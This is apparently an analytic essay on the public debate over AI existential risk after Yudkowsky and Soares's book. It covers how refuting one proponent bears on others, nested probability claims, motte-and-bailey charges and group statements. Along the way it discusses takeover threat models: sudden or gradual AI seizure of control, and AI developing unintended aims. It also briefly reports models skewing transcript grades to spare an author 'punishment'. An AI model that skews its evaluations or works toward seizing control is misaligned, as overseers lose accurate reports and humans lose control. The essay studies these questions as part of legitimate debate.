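So Collier's original claim about FOOM did come from the older writings. Her revised claim is about the book, and careful readers disagree about whether that claim is true.

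A critic can fairly say that an argument needs a premise its author rejects. Collier did this in her review when she reported that Yudkowsky had denied that his argument depends on fast progress, and explained why she disagreed. But she also wrote that he and Soares "don't believe that studying these systems can teach us anything at all", which misreports their belief. As Harms points out, they call the people who study the insides of AI systems "heroes".

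Collier suspected that the real disagreement was about whether gradual progress gives us more than one try. Bensinger's article gives a good example for MIRI's side. A ruler says that his general can never stage a coup, because the general gets only one new soldier a day. But eventually the general will have enough soldiers, and the ruler may not be able to predict what he will do then from his earlier good behaviour.

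Collier answers that taking over the world isn't a single ability that an AI either has or lacks. She expects a wide range of systems that outperform human experts but couldn't defeat everybody, and thinks the outcome in that range depends on how people and other AI systems respond. A commenter went further and compared AI to genetically enhanced humans, who might gain wealth and political office over generations without success depending on getting any one of them right. Either argument would be a reason to doubt that there is one decisive try. The case of the general is still a problem for both, because a ruler can also lose control gradually.

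By the end, Harms and Collier were closer than their essays suggest. Collier said she would agree with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. Harms agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares don't provide an argument that death is certain, and said he would raise an eyebrow at anyone who became as confident as Yudkowsky just from reading them. He thought Collier was faulting them for not giving a watertight proof they had never promised. She answered that they treat doom as inevitable, and that if it is only possible, we have to weigh risks, which could lead to very different policies.

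### "Probably"

Mowshowitz recommended the book to everyone and wanted to change it by one word. He would put "probably" before "dies".

The book's conclusion that building a superintelligence is a terrible idea holds even if doing so would only probably kill everyone. Its case for a treaty depends more on near-certainty. Mowshowitz doesn't endorse an immediate worldwide ban, because he isn't convinced that there is no other way out. He wants governments to start building the ability to agree on and enforce a treaty, in case they need one. Like MacAskill, he rejects the near-certainty view and wants to keep the option of stopping, but he thinks the book will help and is much more worried than MacAskill is.

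Mowshowitz was also generous to Gary Marcus, who called the book deeply flawed. By Mowshowitz's account, Marcus began by listing what he accepted, including that AI might go rogue, that nobody has solved the alignment problem, and that governments should be more concerned. Marcus then rejected the claim in the title. His summary of the argument wasn't perfect. It began with the premise that superintelligence will inevitably come, which Yudkowsky and Soares can't believe if they think a treaty could prevent it. It also included the claim that any AI smarter than us will seek to eliminate all humans, whereas they expect an AI to kill us mainly because we are in the way of something else it wants. But a reader wouldn't conclude from the list of what Marcus accepted that he had refuted everyone who worries about AI.

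Reason's reviewer was less careful. The reviewer objected that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world, so that anything intelligent enough must by definition try to shape it. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict your journey without driving your car. This is a reasonable objection to the definition, but a fault in one book's argument doesn't establish the article's headline claim that superintelligent AI is not coming to kill you. The reviewer also acknowledged that few people publicly endorse Yudkowsky's most extreme proposals, but didn't consider what those who don't endorse them believe.

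A reviewer for the newsletter Changing Lanes made a similar criticism but drew a narrower conclusion. *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, subtitled "The cause of AI safety deserves better than this", argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When reposting the review, the reviewer added new evidence against that argument. Anthropic had asked AI models to grade transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would get the transcript's author "punished", but only 3% of the time when told that a good grade would. The reviewer thought this might be a sign that AI systems were starting to want things.

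## When refuting one proponent counts against the others

Suppose the Changing Lanes reviewer is right that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. That objection also counts against any moderate proponent who relies on the same argument, but some may never have used it. A critic needs to know how other proponents' claims are connected to the one she refuted before she can say what her refutation means for them.

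### At least 5%

In Sam's office, Vera puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 95% and Tom puts it at 5%. If Ruth shows that the chance is below 50%, she refutes Vera but not Tom. If she shows that it is below 1%, she refutes both, because anyone who says 95% is also committed to "at least 5%".

So refuting the weaker claim refutes the stronger one, but not the other way round. Critics will find the weaker claim much harder to refute. Ruth can argue in an hour that nobody could be 95% sure of doom, but to show that the chance is less than one in a hundred, she would have to know a great deal about how AI will develop.

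Only the "at least" claims nest like this. As exact estimates, 95% and 5% contradict each other, and evidence that the true figure is 60% would refute Tom's estimate as well, though that wouldn't help Ruth.

Vera and Tom must also be estimating the chance of the same event. If Tom counts permanent AI rule as well as extinction, showing that extinction has less than a 1% chance may not refute his estimate.

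Critics often show only that Vera has no good argument for 95%, which is weaker than either of these results. She should then become less confident, but the real chance could still be 3% or 70%.

### What each refutation reaches

Proponents can also share premises. Joan, Peter and Maya all assume that people will build AI that outperforms humans at the work that brings power, but they disagree about what will happen next. Joan expects AI to develop unintended aims and seize control after years of gradual progress. Peter expects a dictator to seize control with obedient AI, so suddenly that nobody can catch up. Maya thinks we will hand over control to useful systems whose aims are subtly wrong. She expects this to be sudden, but it would worry her just as much if it took 50 years.

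| Ruth refutes the premise that… | Joan | Peter | Maya |
|---|---|---|---|
| people will build such capable AI | argument fails | argument fails | argument fails |
| the change will be sudden | unaffected | argument fails | wrong about this, but argument stands |
| AI will have unintended aims | argument fails | unaffected | argument fails |
| someone or something will take power by force | argument fails | argument fails | unaffected |

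The premise about capable AI is the only one that all three proponents' arguments depend on. If Ruth can't refute it, she has to refute two of the other premises to defeat all three arguments. Refuting unintended aims and either suddenness or force would be enough, but refuting suddenness and force would leave Maya's argument intact. Critics can easily misjudge how much refuting suddenness affects a case like Maya's. Maya would have to admit a mistake, which would look like damage to her argument, even though it never depended on that premise.

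Even if Ruth refutes all three arguments, their conclusion may still be true, just as the neighbour's bridge may be unsafe regardless of her horoscope.

Refuting one proponent counts against the others only when it refutes a premise that the conclusion requires. AI can't take control of the world unless it becomes capable enough, so refuting the premise that it will would nearly settle the matter. But proponents disagree about how capable it would need to be. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris says there is substantial risk from AI systems that aren't wildly superintelligent, and that people might cede control to systems weaker than the ones in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A proof that superintelligence is impossible would therefore refute the book's argument, but much of the risk that worries Shlegeris would remain.

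The table is also too simple, because real people give some probability to more than one scenario. Christiano, the usual example of someone who expects gradual progress, gave a 30% chance to a sudden takeoff in 2018, as Bensinger recalls in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2022 Christiano said he might go up to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he then lost it. Refuting the sudden scenario would therefore lower Christiano's risk estimate as well as Yudkowsky's.

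How much a refutation lowers a proponent's estimate depends on how much of the estimate comes from the refuted scenario. Suppose a proponent puts the risk at 20%, with 15 points from sudden takeover and 5 from everything else. If Ruth proves that sudden takeover is impossible, the remaining possibilities add up to 85 points, 5 of which are catastrophic. The estimate should fall to about 6% (5/85), assuming her proof doesn't change the relative likelihood of the remaining possibilities.

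A recent exchange shows that a refutation can apply to some proponents and not others. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity, which people extrapolate from animals through humans to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He argued that any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass us. He says his argument requires no further philosophical claim about intelligence.

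Alexander is right that his argument doesn't require an omniscient AI. But Pinker's point about experiments is a problem for someone like Soares, who in 2021 imagined an AI designing lethal nanomachines before anyone could react. It is much less of a problem for Joan, whose AI has years to run experiments.

### A 10% risk and a worldwide ban

An argument that the risk is below 10% also counts against every higher estimate, but an argument against a mild policy doesn't necessarily count against a stricter one. Replying to Bensinger, MacAskill said it was logically possible to think that the risk was 10% and that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but that he didn't know anyone who held this view.

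MIRI's governance researchers come close. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that if there were "only" a 10% chance of human extinction, governments should halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere, possibly for decades. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They don't say that 10% is their own estimate, and MIRI's leadership puts the risk far higher, but this argument doesn't depend on the higher figure.

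Refuting the near-certainty view therefore leaves this case for a ban standing. Ruth would have to attack a different premise, that nothing short of a halt would be enough. Scher and colleagues list some of the alternatives:

- tight regulation and licensing of AI development;
- getting powerful tools to defenders early;
- a single joint project to build advanced AI, so that nobody has to race;
- racing ahead while slowing opponents down.

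If one of these would cut the risk from 10% to a tolerable level, the argument for a halt loses its main support, even though the 10% risk was real.

A higher estimate of the risk doesn't always make people more supportive of a ban, either. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would create some pathways to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course is worse. Peter, who fears dictators, might put the risk at 50% and oppose the treaty because of those pathways. MacAskill leans towards a slight speed-up now, partly because he thinks scarce computing power would then limit how far AI could improve itself through better software alone. If he is right, someone who fears runaway software improvement more than he does has more reason to speed up.

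People can even support the same halt without sharing any premise about what goals AI will have. Scher and colleagues expect some to support it because of mass unemployment or the danger of war. Refuting the whole case for misalignment wouldn't give those people any reason to stop supporting the halt.

### What a disavowal settles

Once Sam has said publicly that he rejects Vera's 95%, Ruth can't attribute it to him without building a collateral straw man. MacAskill similarly rejected the near-certainty view in front of 100,000 people. But if Sam accepts all of Vera's premises as firmly as she does, he is committed to her conclusion even though he says he rejects it, and Ruth can fairly ask where his reasoning differs from hers.

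He may also have helped to spread the claim. Readers of the LessWrong post *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* discussed when to be suspicious of a sensible person whose allies say wild things. One didn't expect people to volunteer criticism of their own side, but did expect them to admit, when challenged, that some of what their side said was crazy. Another proposed testing whether you would post on your group's own channel that the claim is false. Someone who says so only in private, and shares the claim on social media the next day, hasn't really disavowed it. A commenter who disliked such demands warned that if strangers can get answers out of you by threatening your reputation, you will spend a lot of time answering them.

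The test seems fair for associations that people chose. Sam shares a corridor with Vera, but that is no reason to make him answer for her. If he had recommended her book without comment, it would be more reasonable to ask him what he thought of its thesis.

Disavowals also go out of date. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano, now at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He still isn't claiming near-certainty or committing himself to a sudden jump, but a critic who cites him as the calm alternative to Yudkowsky would mislead readers by quoting his older statements as if nothing had changed.

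### One sentence, many signatories

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The nonprofit wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously. Every signatory endorsed that sentence, so a critic who showed that the risk was negligible would refute them all. Refuting the reasons of one signatory, such as Geoffrey Hinton, would not refute the others, because the statement gives no reasons.

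At least one signatory didn't believe the sentence as most people read it. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, saw the headlines, and wrote within days, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had taken the statement to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, and that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

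Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the industry leaders who signed should shut down their data centres at once if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe us out. They guessed that most signatories believed runaway AI was some way off. Schneier agreed, and they may well have been right about the signatories in 2023. But continuing to build AI isn't good evidence that a company's leader is unafraid of it, because he may expect a rival to build it if he stops.

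Signatories of the October 2025 statement on superintelligence disagreed about what it asked for. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* calls for "a prohibition" on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. But The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* quotes a supporter who says this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures.

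Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, objected that such statements create "a false appearance of consensus". He expected supporters to go on to demand that global institutions hold a monopoly over the technology. His worry had some basis, since Scher and colleagues cite the statement's tens of thousands of signatures in their introduction and present their treaty as what such a prohibition could look like in practice. A signatory who thought she was asking for safety measures may be surprised to find her signature counted in the introduction to a plan to limit AI training worldwide. She can say she never agreed to it, and a critic of the treaty should believe her.

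Some coalitions are too broad to be one school of thought. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Pause AI. If a critic refuted Pause AI's case for a pause, the teachers' federation would have no obvious reason to withdraw its support.

Recommending a book commits someone to its claims less than signing a statement does. The Center for AI Safety's *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* lists Yudkowsky and Soares's book next to the organisation's own textbook and describes it, without caveat, as explaining why superintelligence "would lead to human extinction". Ngo put the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, among the people who think doom more likely than not, though that needn't mean he thinks it nearly certain. The endorsements from well-known people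 on Yudkowsky and Soares's website for the book are more cautious. The economist Ben Bernanke recommends it as an account of the risks that advanced AI "could pose", and Schneier, a surprising endorser, calls it a sober book on AI's "very real risks".

None of these people has to defend the near-certainty view, because recommending a book only means thinking it is worth reading. Still, readers tend to assume that the person recommending a book also agrees with it. This misunderstanding is easy to prevent. Shlegeris recommended the book and said in the same sentence that he thought its thesis was wrong.

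Some proponents would rather not mention such disagreements. A commenter on *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, another LessWrong post, thought it a good idea to show two messages side by side on television, one saying that a list of well-liked people agree superintelligence shouldn't be built, and the other that a rogue superintelligence might kill us all. He wouldn't usually take up the audience's attention explaining that some people on the list reject the second message, though he thought it would probably be a mistake to say falsely that they accept it. But the audience will come away believing that they do anyway. If a critic then treats everyone on the list as a believer, the people on it can complain, but whoever arranged the broadcast hardly can. MacAskill had noticed a similar mood on Twitter, that "we should be uniting rather than disagreeing", and thought it would be bad to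 go along with it.

### Motte and bailey

When a moderate proponent disavows a bold claim, critics sometimes say that the whole movement is using a motte and bailey. The term comes from Shackel's *The vacuity of postmodernist methodology* (2005). A motte is a stone tower on a mound, easy to defend but miserable to live in. The bailey is the pleasant land around it, which is hard to defend. In an argument, somebody makes a bold claim, retreats to a safe one when challenged, and returns to the bold one when the challenger has left.

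The charge is fair against a single speaker. Shlegeris made something close to it against Yudkowsky and Soares, who count as one speaker because they wrote their book together. They often state the thesis with its conditions, but he says they also frequently state or imply the claim in the book's title without them. He is quite sympathetic to the version with conditions but has "a huge problem" with moving between the two.

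His reason is that superintelligence may arrive in a world unlike today's. It could be decades away, and by then fairly powerful AI might have been around for years and researchers might have far more practice. To get from the conditional thesis to the title, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further premise, that none of these differences matters to the outcome. Shlegeris thinks they believe this premise, which Harms's reading of the thesis supports, but complains that they say almost nothing about it in the book. In that case they hold the bold claim openly and haven't defended it enough, which is a more ordinary fault than retreating to the conditional thesis when challenged.

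The motte-and-bailey charge fails when the two claims belong to different people. If Ruth tells Sam that he says "one in ten" under pressure and "everyone dies" when he thinks nobody is checking, Sam can reply that he has never said the second thing. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes how hard it can be to rebut the charge. One group consistently makes a sensible claim, another a crazy one, and a third switches between them. An outsider who has met the third group will assume the first group is switching too, so no quotation from Sam could change her mind. And with many people arguing separately, you would expect bold and safe claims to appear side by side even if nobody switched, as the title of *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* suggests.

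Ruth could answer that she is accusing a doctrine, and that its believers can jointly sustain it if some advance the bold version while others defend the safe one. This answer would work against a movement whose members had agreed to a creed. Proponents of the case for AI existential risk have no such creed, so she would need to show that the people in question act as a single group.

Lewiński counts several people as one party in an argument so long as they consistently argue for a given position, as members of a political party do in parliament. The LessWrong post gives a more awkward example from Finland, where the parties' youth organisations often make more radical claims than the parties themselves. This is probably partly deliberate and partly due to the members' youth. Outsiders can't tell how much is deliberate, which suits the parties very well.

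Shlegeris and Yudkowsky aren't one party on this definition, because they publicly argue against each other about both the risk and the remedy. MIRI is a better candidate, because its president and co-founder say that everyone will die, while its governance researchers say that even a 10% risk would justify a treaty. Scher and colleagues do nothing wrong, though, by quoting the book's thesis in their first sentence and then arguing that the treaty makes sense even if the thesis is too strong. People often argue this way ("it'll rain, and even if it doesn't, you'll be cold without a coat"). It would become a motte-and-bailey trick if MIRI then treated agreement that a 10% risk is too high as agreement that everyone will die.

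A careful claim can also become a bold one without anybody planning it. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* quotes an account of "hedge drift", in which a claim gradually loses its caveats as other people repeat it. Someone who expects this and does nothing benefits from the bold version while having to defend only the careful one. The post advises saying openly what else you want when you ask people to agree to a simple statement. It credits MIRI with doing this fairly consistently, for instance by saying that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres.

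### Matching the target to the question

Whether it matters that a refutation reaches only some proponents depends on what the critic wanted to find out.

| The critic's question | What she should answer | What a successful refutation leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the conclusion true? | The best-supported arguments for it, by every route she can find | Whether there is an argument nobody has thought of |
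| Is this book right? | The book's own thesis and reasons | Whether weaker claims are true |
| Should this law pass? | The case for this law, including reasons that have nothing to do with misalignment | Whether AI is dangerous, and whether another law would help |
| Is this group reliable? | Its record of forecasts, and how it deals with mistakes | Whether it is right this time |

Critics asking whether a group is reliable may be tempted to judge it by one of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fallacies warns against careless inferences from members to groups and from groups to members. An investigative team made up of excellent researchers may still be bad because they can't work together. Similarly, a group of careful forecasters could be unreliable if they all copied the same person, and a group with one wild member could be reliable if the others corrected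 him. *Mob and Bailey* suggests looking at how a group is organised. If a university club breaks the rules, you can talk to its president. AI safety has no president, so a critic would have to look at who corrects whom and whether people accept the corrections.

The obvious objection is that hardly anybody keeps these questions apart. Piper's review in The Argument was about one book, but most of her readers presumably wanted to know whether AI was likely to kill them. Alexander's letter to Pinker mixes the questions on purpose. He announces that he will deal with Pinker's arguments first and then impugn his honour, and he goes through predictions about AI that Pinker got wrong in 2019, 2022 and 2023. These errors bear on Pinker's reliability, but Alexander also uses them as evidence that AI will keep improving.

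Readers who mix the questions are sometimes being reasonable. Most people can't check the arguments themselves, so they look at how well the best-known defenders do. Suppose a reader thinks it is 50% likely that a good argument for AI existential risk exists, and that if it does, there is an 80% chance that Yudkowsky and Soares put it in their book. She reads the book and finds only bad arguments. Her estimate that a good argument exists should fall from 50% to about 17%. If she had known that many proponents argue quite differently, she might have given the book only a 40% chance of containing the good argument if one exists, and her estimate should then fall only to about 38%.

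So refuting Yudkowsky and Soares counts against other proponents, even ones who share none of their premises, and it counts more with readers who think the book represents them all. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes from such a reader. The reviewer had seen the names on the 2023 statement and was excited for the book to explain why all those experts were so concerned, but was disappointed. One of those experts, Schneier, had said two years earlier that he didn't expect AI to cause human extinction.
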